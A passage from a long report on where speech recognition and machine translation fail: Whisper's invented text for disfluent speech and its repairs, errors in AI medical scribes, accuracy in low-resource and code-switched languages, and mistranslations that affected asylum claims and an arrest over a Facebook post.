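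These averages combine kinds of aphasia with very different error rates. The average error rate across the six services was 13% for people who speak fluently but get words wrong and 21% for those who struggle to get words out. Whisper ranked third for the mildest type and last for the most severe, so a clinic that chose a service by its overall score could choose badly for its most severely affected patients.

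Mei and colleagues confirmed inventions in 56 files, all transcribed by Whisper, and 53 of them were recordings of people with aphasia. They found inventions in 1.2% of the aphasia files and 0.2% of the control files, a much wider gap than in the earlier study. Their search method may have widened the gap, because they reviewed only 1,198 files by hand, chosen for extreme scores on automatic measures of error. Transcripts of speakers with aphasia have more errors of every kind, so their files were more likely to be chosen. The earlier study also excluded text in another language, which appeared in 35 of the 56 files.

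The second team also edited some of the recordings, for example by adding a few seconds of silence. Whisper then produced 85 inventions in the aphasia recordings and 65 in the control recordings, where it had produced only three before. This suggests that fluent speakers are also at risk when their recordings contain enough silence.

Stuttered speech can cause Whisper to invent text even without a long pause. In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu tested two versions of Whisper on about 2,600 three-second podcast clips.

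| Speech | Invented text, large-v2 (2022) | Invented text, large-v3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Stuttered, all types | 14% | 2.9% |
| Stuttered, with repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

The newer version is much better, though it still invents text about three times as often for stuttered speech as for fluent speech. Some of the invented text is insulting, such as when it transcribed a stuttered "earth" as a string of "oink"s. A repeated sound may partly explain this. If so, Mei and colleagues would have classed it as an ordinary transcription error, so the rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable. Three-second clips also give the model unusually little context.

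### Which transcript is correct

Disfluent speech can have more than one correct transcript. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a sentence that began "H- h- he he wanted to". All six chose the most heavily edited version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", which removed the stutters, fillers and repeated phrases. They said it came closest to what the speaker meant.

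A speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery may need the stutters and repetitions that the patient wants removed from an email, so a transcript that suits one use could be useless for the other. In this audit, average error rates for speakers with aphasia stayed within 2 percentage points whichever version of the transcript the researchers treated as correct, but the choice did change how the services ranked.

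Six people from one support group can't represent everyone with aphasia, let alone people with other speech differences. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, argue that a word-for-word transcript gives people who stutter control over how their speech appears. By that standard, the newer Whisper is worse in one respect. When a speaker repeated the first sound of "just", the older version wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and the newer one wrote "so just". The people in the aphasia survey would presumably have preferred the newer version's transcript.

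Knowing how stuttering sounds also matters for labelling it. Sridhar, who transcribed the clips, corrected the original labels on more than a quarter of them, mostly because earlier annotators had confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation. A drawn-out "ummmm" can be either, and a strained voice is one way to tell them apart.

### Other recognisers

Neither AphasiaBank study found invented text from any service except Whisper, and in 2024 Koenecke and colleagues described the problem as specific to OpenAI. The evidence for that was always thin. The 2024 study reported on invented text from other services only for the 187 clips on which Whisper had already failed, and another system might fail on different clips. The second study only spot-checked the other services' transcripts.

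Newer recognisers often have a large language model as their decoder, which gives them the same weakness. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a paper about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper. They used 1,000 clips of sounds such as wind and machine hum, some with very faint speech. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25% of the clips that had no transcribable speech, and Fun-ASR for 29%. The paper's own system, which estimates how reliable the sound is before transcribing it, did so for 4.5%.

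Xu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, chose these clips because they were likely to cause recognition errors, so the percentages would be much lower in ordinary use. But they still show that other recognisers besides Whisper invent text.

Models trained on Whisper's output may also learn to invent sentences. Developers often train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the obvious inventions. Zolkepli argues that this filtering hides the fault without fixing it, because the new model never sees a noisy clip whose correct transcript is empty. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli tested only versions of Whisper, not models trained on its output. NVIDIA trained at least one of those models, Canary, with extra non-speech audio to prevent the problem.

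Published rates of invented text for Whisper vary widely. The large-v3 version wrote words on 62% of Zolkepli's clips of quiet room noise and 97% of the music clips. If a lone full stop counts as output, both figures rise to 100%. Results also depend on whether the built-in safeguard is on and, above all, on the recordings. When Zolkepli searched existing collections for clear failures, 55% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, had one. The rate was 0.4% for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but has been cut down to the speech, and 0.05% for recordings of parliamentary debates. Testing Whisper only on tidy recordings will therefore make invented text look rare.

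### What the repairs achieve and cost

The simplest fix is to use a separate program that detects voices and removes all other audio before Whisper starts. Another is to check the transcript against a list of phrases that Whisper is known to invent and delete any matches. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compare both with their own method in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*.

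Their method changes the decoder's internal numbers. They collected noise clips for which Whisper produced text and others for which it correctly produced none, then found the patterns in these numbers that best separated the two groups. Their software subtracts those patterns during transcription, which makes the model more likely to detect that there is no speech. The gated version does this only when Whisper's estimated chance of no speech is already 5% or more. The table shows results for large-v3, with noise figures averaged over three collections. The two figures in the other columns are for clearer and harder audiobook recordings.

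| Repair | Noise clips with invented text | Word error rate | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (built-in safeguard only) | 47% | 4.1% / 5.9% | 0.04% / 0% |
| Phrase list | 44% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtraction, gated | 4.1% | 6.2% / 6.6% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Subtraction, always on | 0.9% | 13.0% / 13.1% | 10.5% / 11.5% |

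The plain voice detector seems to offer the best trade-off, since it removes nearly as many inventions as the gated method without losing accuracy. The new method has the advantage of needing no second program. The phrase list did badly because it was short. Zolkepli's list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages matches 54% of what large-v3 writes over blank recordings, but a filter that long would also delete many things that people really say, such as "thank you".

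Aparin and colleagues adjust the encoder instead, so that the decoder is less likely to treat sounds without speech as speech. With their strongest setting, the share of noise clips with invented text fell from 87% to 27%, but error rates on English audiobooks rose from 2.1% to 3.7% for the clearer recordings and from 4.0% to 7.6% for the harder ones. On one Chinese test, the share of wrong characters rose from 9% to 60%, a failure that testing only in English would have missed. The researchers think Chinese errors rose so much partly because the tool they used to find the relevant patterns had not been trained on Chinese speech.

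The other option is to retrain Whisper on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli shows that this can make the model miss real speech too. One Malay version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original, and wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

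As a remedy, Zolkepli added training recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model has to use the audio to tell spoken phrases from invented ones. The best resulting model wrote words for 1 of the 42 room-noise clips, down from 26, and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. On real-world recordings without speech, it still wrote words 48% of the time, down from almost always. English errors rose only slightly, from 3.5% to 4.1% of words, but the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 31% to 40%, so the loss of accuracy would mostly affect speakers of other languages.

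It is hard to say how much these repairs would help the people in the AphasiaBank recordings. The noise tests use clips with no speech, whereas the text Whisper invents for speakers with aphasia mostly follows real words. The tests of ordinary accuracy rely heavily on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings whose speakers rarely stop mid-sentence or repeat a sound. A repair that makes Whisper produce less text could delete the real words of somebody who speaks faintly or haltingly, and this would barely change the scores on these tests.

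### AI notes in medical records

An invented sentence is especially dangerous in a medical record, where another doctor may act on it years later. Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note for the patient's file. NHS England urged health providers in January 2026 to adopt them and listed the first 19 suppliers, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). These products don't necessarily use Whisper.

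An AI scribe can introduce errors even when the transcript is right, because a language model then summarises it. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then settled on a wrist brace, and one scribe's note recorded the splint as applied.

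Real patients have found similar mistakes. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, polled 4,039 adults and collected 44 personal accounts for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient who worked in healthcare spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the notes didn't match what they had meant to say.

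The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives further cases from the watchdog. In one, "null" was dropped from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had ruled out. This is the same kind of error as the missing *no* in the tenant's interview. Another note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The Prozac instruction looks very much like a hallucinated fact, although The Next Web comments that nobody in these cases was misled by one.

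Accounts patients chose to send in can't show how common such errors are. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes, and one patient told it that a letter had become more accurate. The Next Web reports that the medicines regulator has not classed scribes as medical devices, a step that would require them to be tested for safety and effectiveness before clinics could use them.

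NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes staff responsible for checking each note before it goes into the record. In practice, patients rather than staff have often noticed the errors. A patient who reads little English will struggle to do that, and the software may also transcribe their speech less accurately.

Healthwatch England reports that patients worry about this for people whose first language isn't English and people with regional accents, but it has no measurements. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that hesitation could also make Whisper invent more text for second-language speakers. Their interviews can't confirm this or rule it out, because the estimated effect of having English as a first language was only about a fifth of its standard error.

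## Speech recognition in languages with few recordings

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and Whisper covers 99 of them. Developers have had little reason to add the others, because recording and transcribing a small language is expensive and barely changes a system's score on the standard tests. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before.

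*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system gets no more than one character in ten wrong, on average, in 78% of the 1,570 languages evaluated. That is a large advance on earlier recognisers. But much of the test speech was read aloud, and getting one character in ten wrong can put errors in far more than one word in ten.

### How Omnilingual learns a language

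Untranscribed speech is much easier to find than transcripts, so Meta's team first trained an encoder on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. The training software hides short stretches of a recording, and the encoder must pick each missing sound from a list that also contains 100 wrong candidates from elsewhere in the same recording. It improves by learning which sounds tend to occur together.

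The team then attached a decoder and trained it together with the encoder on transcribed speech. One version of the decoder turns each slice of sound directly into characters. The more accurate version works like Whisper's decoder. The largest model is called 7B, after the roughly 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in its encoder.

Meta commissioned new recordings in 348 languages through local organisations, which recruited and paid native speakers. It planned to record ten speakers per language, each talking for an hour in response to questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. Transcribing the recordings was often harder. Some speakers weren't comfortable writing their language, or had no device that could type its script, so other people typed the transcripts or digitised handwritten notes.

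A separate version of Omnilingual can transcribe languages for which it had no transcripts in training. It was trained on sets of recordings in a single language, with transcripts for all but the last, which it had to transcribe. A speaker of an unsupported language can therefore supply a few short recordings with transcripts, then the recording they want transcribed, without retraining the model.

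Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages left out of training. With ten examples, 14.4% of characters were wrong on average, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. In one test without German in the training data, the speaker said "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). A version without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes", while the version with examples spelt "was" and "nächstes" correctly. The version without examples already had the sounds roughly right, so the examples mainly helped with German spelling.

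Giving a model ten examples of a language works much less well than training it on many hours of data. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested the ten-example method on seven African languages. Its word error rate was 6 to 37 percentage points higher, and 19 points higher on average, than that of a smaller Omnilingual model trained further on recordings of each language. Omnilingual's original training had already included all seven languages, so the results could be worse for a language that is new to it.

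### One wrong character in ten

The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added characters divided by the number of characters in the reference transcript. Omnilingual's target is a rate of 10% or less. Whether a language meets this target depends heavily on how much transcribed speech was available for training.

| Hours of transcribed training speech | Languages | Languages meeting the target | Share |
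|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 | 546 | 195 | 36% |

The sharp drop below ten hours may partly reflect the type of speech tested. Meta's newly commissioned recordings of spontaneous speech average just under ten hours per language, so many languages in the bottom row were probably tested on them. The recordings for many languages in the upper rows come from an older collection of mostly religious texts, read aloud by a few speakers per language.

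One wrong character makes a word wrong, so a transcript that barely meets the target can have a high word error rate. If 10% of characters were wrong at random, 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one error. Real errors tend to cluster, and the effect varies between languages. In tests by Olufemi and colleagues, the character error rate was 17% of the word error rate in Shona, 25% in Luganda and 41% in Amharic, where each character stands for a syllable. If those ratios held, a transcript with 10% of its characters wrong would have about 59% of its words wrong in Shona, 40% in Luganda and 24% in Amharic.

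Many languages do better than the target, and the average across all 1,570 is 7.1%. A fluent reader can also understand a misspelling such as "komt". But a researcher who searches the transcripts for a keyword, or counts how often people use it, will miss every misspelt occurrence.

### When a correct transcript counts as wrong

Both error rates assume that each word has one correct spelling. Norwegian has many recordings, but it shows the problem clearly because it has two written standards, Nynorsk and Bokmål. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that means "Have I covered myself with song and playing the harp". If the reference is in Nynorsk and the recogniser writes Bokmål, both rates count the differences in spelling as errors, even if the recogniser identified every word correctly.

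| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Har | eg | dekt | meg | med | song | og | harpespel |
| Transcript | Har | jeg | dekket | meg | med | sang | og | harpespill |
| Character errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The recogniser identified every spoken word correctly, yet four of the eight words count as wrong, a word error rate of 50%. The character error rate is lower, at 16% (6 errors in 37 characters, including spaces), but would still miss Omnilingual's target. Lau and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on Bokmål and found a word error rate of 24% on a mostly Bokmål test set and 49% on a mostly Nynorsk one. Most of the wrong words they inspected were spelling variants.

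Many low-resource languages have no agreed written standard. People write Taiwanese Southern Min in Chinese characters, in Latin letters or in a mixture. Volunteers who prepared sentences for Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recordings, told Lau and colleagues that most speakers don't read or write the language well and that those who do prefer different systems. The volunteers printed every prompt in both scripts so that anyone could take part. Speakers read each prompt only once, so a recogniser that wrote exactly what they said would appear to have missed half the text.

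One solution is to accept several spellings of a word. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, had 133 annotators check lists of acceptable forms for recordings in 22 Indian languages. The resulting lists average 1.5 forms per word, any of which counts as correct. An earlier method of this kind, which used a language model to generate the variants, lowered measured error rates by 6.3 points.

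Lenient scoring can also hide real errors. Without its tone marks, the Yoruba word *igba* could mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg". Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) point out in *AfriSwitch* that researchers often delete such marks before scoring, which counts a word as correct even though the recogniser hasn't identified it. The software's confidence scores don't help find these mistakes. In Fongbe, a tonal language of Benin, *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) found wrong tone marks that changed the meaning of transcriptions with high confidence scores.

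### Several varieties under one name

A speech recognition system that lists a language as supported may cover only one of its varieties. FLEURS, a widely used test collection, consists of Wikipedia sentences translated into about 100 languages and read aloud. Lau and colleagues found that its Fula recordings contain only a variety spoken in Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers. Almost all its "Egyptian" Arabic is Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people use in schools and religious settings rather than in everyday conversation.

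The Cantonese part of FLEURS is transcribed in Standard Written Chinese, which is based largely on Mandarin, instead of written Cantonese. A recogniser that rewrites Cantonese speech in this form can therefore score well, while a faithful transcript counts as wrong. People who compile recordings also mislabel languages. Speakers who checked samples from 206 of Meta's newly recorded languages for the company found the wrong language code in 20.

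Error rates can differ widely between varieties of a language, even when they are correctly labelled. For Kannada, a major language of southern India, the best recogniser tested by Bhogale and colleagues had a word error rate of 55% in the northern district of Koppal and 18% in Hassan, further south. These figures are rough because the Kannada recordings average less than six minutes per district, but several northern districts had similarly high rates.

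### Text in the wrong language

A recogniser that covers many languages must also identify the language being spoken. If it identifies the wrong one, the transcript may be in another language or script. Olufemi and colleagues trained a small version of Whisper on Luganda, which Whisper doesn't officially support. The trained model still produced long stretches of English for 124 of 638 test recordings. These transcripts look like the false text Whisper can produce from silent audio, but these recordings contained speech throughout.

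*LoASR-Bench* (2026), a test of newer speech models in 25 languages, also found that the models often confused languages and scripts. Telling the recogniser the language in advance helps. Omnilingual accepts a label for the language and script, and supplying it cut the character error rate from 11.8% to 7.9% in one experiment on Common Voice recordings.

A label names only one language, but many people use two in a single sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In an example from Ashungafac and colleagues, a Swahili speaker describing a building job uses the English phrase "plaster work" several times. Omnilingual left the phrase out every time, so its transcript shows that the speaker has finished 90% of something, but not what. The omission adds only a few errors to a 33-word passage, so it barely raises the overall word error rate.

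### Spontaneous speech in African languages

The Swahili recording is one of nearly 19,000 that Ashungafac and colleagues collected from YouTube videos and podcasts, all chosen because they contain code-switching. They tested five systems on 12 languages in August 2026. The table gives word error rates for six of the languages and leaves out Sahara V2, an older version of Sahara V2.5.

| Language | Sahara V2.5 | Omnilingual 7B | Gemini 3.6 | ElevenLabs |
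|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 34% | 39% | 36% | 39% |
| Hausa | 32% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Amharic | 25% | 52% | 45% | 52% |
| Wolof | 28% | 37% | 64% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 46% | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| Luganda | 44% | 85% | 96% | 91% |
| Average of all 12 | 36% | 51% | 55% | 56% |

All three researchers work for Intron, which makes Sahara, so Sahara's lead needs independent confirmation. Some of the errors are differences in spelling. Gemini, for instance, wrote "Williams College" in Amharic script where the reference had Latin letters, and every such word counted as wrong. However, the researchers made the test easier by telling each system the main language of every recording.

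The high error rates are credible. Olufemi and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University's African campus, found that Omnilingual 7B had an average error rate of 52% on recordings of people describing pictures in 19 African languages. They hadn't chosen the recordings for code-switching, so code-switching can't be the only reason for such high rates. For Luganda, however, the model's error rate was 32% on their recordings and 85% on the YouTube and podcast recordings, so a single accuracy figure for a language means little without a description of the speech it was measured on.

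### Clinical interviews in India

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on 162 interviews from a psychiatric and neurological hospital that treats many poor patients. Staff recorded 110 patients and 7 doctors or therapists on ordinary mobile phones in busy wards and consulting rooms, and two psychiatrists checked every recording. The table gives word error rates measured against human transcripts, with a dash where a system wasn't tested.

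| System | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam (Saarika 2.5) | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemma 3n | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| Vaani Whisper | – | 44% | 75% |
| Omnilingual 7B | 59% | 44% | 77% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| IndicWhisper | – | 70% | 97% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Gemini, a general-purpose model, performed best, ahead of systems built for Indian languages, such as Sarvam. Every system did worst on Kannada. In a typical Kannada patient interview, Whisper left out 77% of the words and Google's service left out 84%. Sarvam more often added words, which Kumar and colleagues suspect were invented.

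They compared groups of speakers only for Sarvam, the most accurate system that recorded when each word was spoken.

| | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' speech | 47% | 56% | 72% | 57% |
| Doctors' speech | 44% | 45% | 63% | 50% |
| Interviews with patients who had no degree | 32% | 39% | 54% | 43% |
| Interviews with patients who had a degree | 33% | 37% | 49% | 38% |

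Patients had higher error rates than doctors in all three languages. They tend to speak in short or broken sentences, and the microphone may also have picked them up less well. The effect of education is less certain than the last column suggests. Most of the English interviews were with graduates and most of the others weren't, so part of the overall gap between graduates and non-graduates comes from the mix of languages. The English interviews alone showed no such gap.

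Women had a higher error rate than men in Hindi (56% against 47%) but a lower one in the other two languages. The figures that combine gender with role are unreliable. According to the study's text, male patients had the most errors, but its table shows a higher rate for male doctors. The study also included only seven clinicians, so one or two speakers could determine the result.

### Improvement, and how much of it is real

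Coverage has improved quickly. On the 81 FLEURS languages that Whisper also supports, Omnilingual 7B has an average character error rate of 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper large-v3. Sahara's average error rate on African code-switched speech fell from 60% to 36% after one update. Small teams can make progress too. *From Speech to Text Corpora* reports a word error rate of 9.5% for Fongbe after training on just 12 hours of speech, although it warns that the error rate may be higher on ordinary recordings.

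The best evidence that tests on read-aloud speech overstate these systems' accuracy comes from Meta itself. Thirteen of the languages in its new, mostly spontaneous recordings were already in older collections. A model trained only on the older collections got 39.5% of characters wrong on the new recordings. Adding the new material to the training data cut this to 11.5%. The first model had been trained on these languages, but mostly on clean recordings of people reading.

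Olufemi and colleagues compared the two kinds of speech directly for six languages. These are Omnilingual 7B's word error rates.

| Language | Read aloud (FLEURS) | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 12% | 35% |
| Shona | 15% | 25% |
| Amharic | 16% | 34% |
| Fula | 44% | 53% |
| Luganda | 42% | 32% |
| Oromo | 60% | 45% |

Read-aloud speech was easier to recognise in four languages and harder in two, though the read-aloud figure for Oromo comes from only 41 recordings. Omnilingual was also trained partly on FLEURS, which may have helped it recognise the read sentences.

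Training data may matter as much as the style of speech. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested models in 14 African languages, first on mainly read speech and then on spontaneous speech. The average error rate of a simpler Omnilingual model rose from 27% to 32%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 37% to 32%. In Kinyarwanda, however, the Omnilingual model's rate fell from 22% to 10%. Much of the spontaneous speech came from the African Next Voices collection, which Meta also used to train Omnilingual. The researchers had to make their own test sets from parts of that collection, so the model may have trained on some of the same recordings.

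Results from other regions are mostly similar. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that systems with good scores on FLEURS and Common Voice did poorly on YouTube speech from Arabic-speaking countries and Southeast Asia. On Bhogale and colleagues' Indian recordings, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 22% for read speech and nearly 39% for conversation, but the conversations were recorded over the telephone, which lowers the sound quality. They also found a gap of more than 5 points between Gemini's results for graduates and for people with no schooling. The other systems had almost no such gap, but two of them come from Sarvam, where some of the researchers work.

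Omnilingual's figure of 78% is therefore a reasonable guide to clear, read speech in the languages it covers, but too high for interviews or everyday conversation. Keren and colleagues report that health workers in Nigeria already use the system to transcribe Hausa in community clinics. It got 39% of Hausa words wrong in the code-switched recordings.

### Who controls the recordings

Communities can lose control of their speech data. Meta's partners told the company that large technology firms should reinvest in creating and maintaining open language data instead of only using it. Keren and colleagues present paying native speakers as one response. They acknowledge that some communities may prefer to volunteer and that others may feel financial pressure to take part, though they say they saw no sign of such pressure. This is Meta's own account of its partners' views, and speakers might tell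 someone else something different.

Payment doesn't give speakers a say in how their recordings are used. Meta has released the recordings and models publicly, and it concedes that others could use such tools for surveillance or for moderation that a community doesn't want. In another project, Ashungafac and colleagues paid transcribers $10 to $50 an hour but took the speech from videos and podcasts with permissive licences. A licence to reuse a podcast is not quite the same as a guest's agreement to have their voice in a test set. The native speakers who checked transcripts for Olufemi and colleagues were unpaid volunteers, though those who did enough of the work could become co-authors.

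Whoever prepares the recordings also decides which spelling and variety count as correct. The Taiwanese volunteers had to make that choice without an agreed standard. Lau and colleagues suggest that communities could use such projects to settle on a way of writing their language. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, go further and argue that speakers should help govern the systems and judge which errors are trivial and which are offensive or change the meaning. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't include a survey of what speakers want.

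## Machine translation in asylum claims and on social media

Translation software can change the meaning of a text even when the original has no errors. Most systems now produce a translation much as Whisper produces a transcript, by choosing one probable token after another. The output is usually fluent whether or not it is accurate, so readers who don't know the original language, including judges and police officers in some documented cases, can't easily spot mistakes.

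### Asylum statements

An applicant for asylum in the United States fills in a form in English, usually adds a written statement, and later tells the same story in an interview or in court. Officials compare the versions and can reject the claim over a contradiction.

Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan who said in her first interviews that she had gone through an event alone. Her written statement seemed to mention other people, and a judge rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, who works with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators, reviewed the documents and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". The network's own account, *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, adds that the tool did this throughout the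 statement and that the woman won her case after human translators stepped in. Neither account names the tool.

The same network took on the case of a domestic violence survivor who described abuse by *mi jefe*. The phrase normally means "my boss", but many Spanish speakers also use it for their father. The software translated it as "my boss", which made family abuse look like workplace abuse, and the authorities at first denied asylum.

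Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, interviewed a Brazilian man it calls Carlos, who can't read or write. He spent six months in immigration detention, and for much of that time he couldn't communicate with officials or other detainees. To complete his asylum papers, he spoke into a tablet, and an app translated what he said. The form that reached the court had the wrong city and state, and some sentences came out reversed. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, thinks the first attempts to secure his release failed because of these errors. He got out in May 2020.

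Carlos speaks Portuguese, which has plenty of text for training translation software, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain his case. The tablet may have transcribed his speech incorrectly before translating it.

Nearly all of these cases come from one organisation, which provides human translation and campaigns for it. That doesn't make them untrue, but its translators mostly see cases in which something has already gone wrong. Context reports that one of the organisation's translators had seen problems from machine translation in 40% of the Afghan cases he worked on. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen, from the organisation's Afghan team, expects that at least 40% of asylum decisions on Afghans would be wrong if people relied on machines. The first figure describes one man's caseload and the second is a forecast, so neither is an estimate of how many decisions machine translation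 has actually made wrong.

It is also unclear how often such software is used in the asylum system. ProPublica reported in 2019 that immigration officers were told to use Google Translate when vetting applicants' social media accounts. LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge, three large translation companies with contracts at federal immigration agencies, all advertise machine translation, but Rest of World notes that each agency decides whether to use it.

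Google told Context that it tests each of the 133 languages it then supported to a high standard, and that the service is free. OpenAI declined to comment but referred to its rules, which at the time barred using ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum. The Justice Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, did not reply.

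### How "I" becomes "we"

Rest of World doesn't explain the pronoun swap, but Pashto grammar is a possible cause. In a past-tense sentence with an object, the Pashto word for "I" is *mā*, so "I saw him" is *Mā hagha wəlid*. In Dari, Afghanistan's other main language, a word with the same sound and spelling means "we". Dari is a variety of Persian, and far more Persian than Pashto is available online. A system trained on much more Persian could mistake the Pashto *mā* for the Persian word and write "We saw him."

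An asylum statement mostly describes past events, so this mistake would recur from sentence to sentence, as Respond Crisis Translation says it did. This explanation remains a guess, and the reports disagree on the language, since PBS describes the woman's statement as Dari. A similar mistake is possible in Dari. Many Afghans say *ma* for "I" in everyday speech, where the written standard has *man*. Software that handles only the standard could easily mistake *ma* for *mā*, "we".

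Translation software may also have to guess a person's gender when the original has no pronoun. In Spanish, *Llegó de noche y me amenazó* means that somebody arrived at night and threatened the speaker. The verb endings show that it was one person, but not whether it was a man or a woman. English needs a subject, so the software has to supply one, and "he" is the more likely choice in a sentence about threats. If the software chooses "he" when the applicant was describing her mother-in-law, the English statement describes a man, and her interview will seem to contradict it.

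Translation apps can mistranslate names that are also ordinary words. Context reports that apps have translated people's names as months of the year. *Julio*, for instance, is both a common Spanish first name and the word for July. Capital letters help distinguish the name from the month in Spanish, but Pashto and Dari use Arabic script, which has no capitals.

Machine translation is also less reliable for words that rarely appear in the training text. Yaseen found that the tools he tried couldn't translate the terms for some relatives in Dari dialects, or some military ranks. A former soldier who fought alongside American troops may need his rank translated correctly, because it helps show why the Taliban would come after him. Damian Harris-Hernandez, co-founder of the Refugee Translation Project in New York, told Rest of World that applicants' handwritten personal statements often contain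 idioms and metaphors that make no sense when translated literally.

Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think-tank, adds that models trained mostly on English tend to interpret other languages through it. Dari, for example, has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, while English uses "uncle" for both. A model that learned mainly from English has had fewer examples of the distinction to learn from.

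### Posts with the wrong meaning

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself next to a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*, which draws on the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. Israeli police arrested him, and a police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*.

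The bulldozer in the picture seemed to support the mistranslated caption, because Palestinian attackers had used such vehicles before, according to The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police soon released the man and admitted their mistake, and Facebook acknowledged its translation system's error. An officer who checked both translations might have been reassured that they agreed, even though the same company's software had produced both.

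The cause of the error is uncertain. Arabic speakers told *Haaretz* that Facebook's transliteration of the Arabic into Latin letters wasn't a real word but could look like the verb "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls this explanation puzzling. Translation software normally works directly from the Arabic letters, so a resemblance between Latin spellings doesn't show how the error happened. The software may have had trouble with a short, informal greeting that had no other text around it.

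Facebook's Burmese-to-English translation had the opposite fault and made a threat look harmless. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Reuters, 2018) examined posts attacking the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. About 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown in Myanmar over the previous year. One post from August 2017 began "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", using a slur for the Rohingya, and then demanded that none be left alive. Reuters quotes Facebook's English version as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

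A Facebook official told Reuters that the company's systems had difficulty with Burmese script because of the way fonts often display it. At the time, many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a font that assigns some character codes to different letters from those in Unicode, the international standard. Software designed for one therefore gets letters wrong when text is written in the other. The official was talking about detecting hate speech, but the same problem would affect translation and could explain why the "rainbow" sentence has almost nothing in common with the original.

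Facebook switched the Burmese feature off on 28 August 2018, less than two weeks after the investigation appeared. A spokeswoman said the article and user feedback had prompted the decision, according to The Fiji Times. This mistranslation would have misled any English-speaking employee, researcher or journalist who used the feature to look for incitement, though nobody has shown that it let an attack go ahead.

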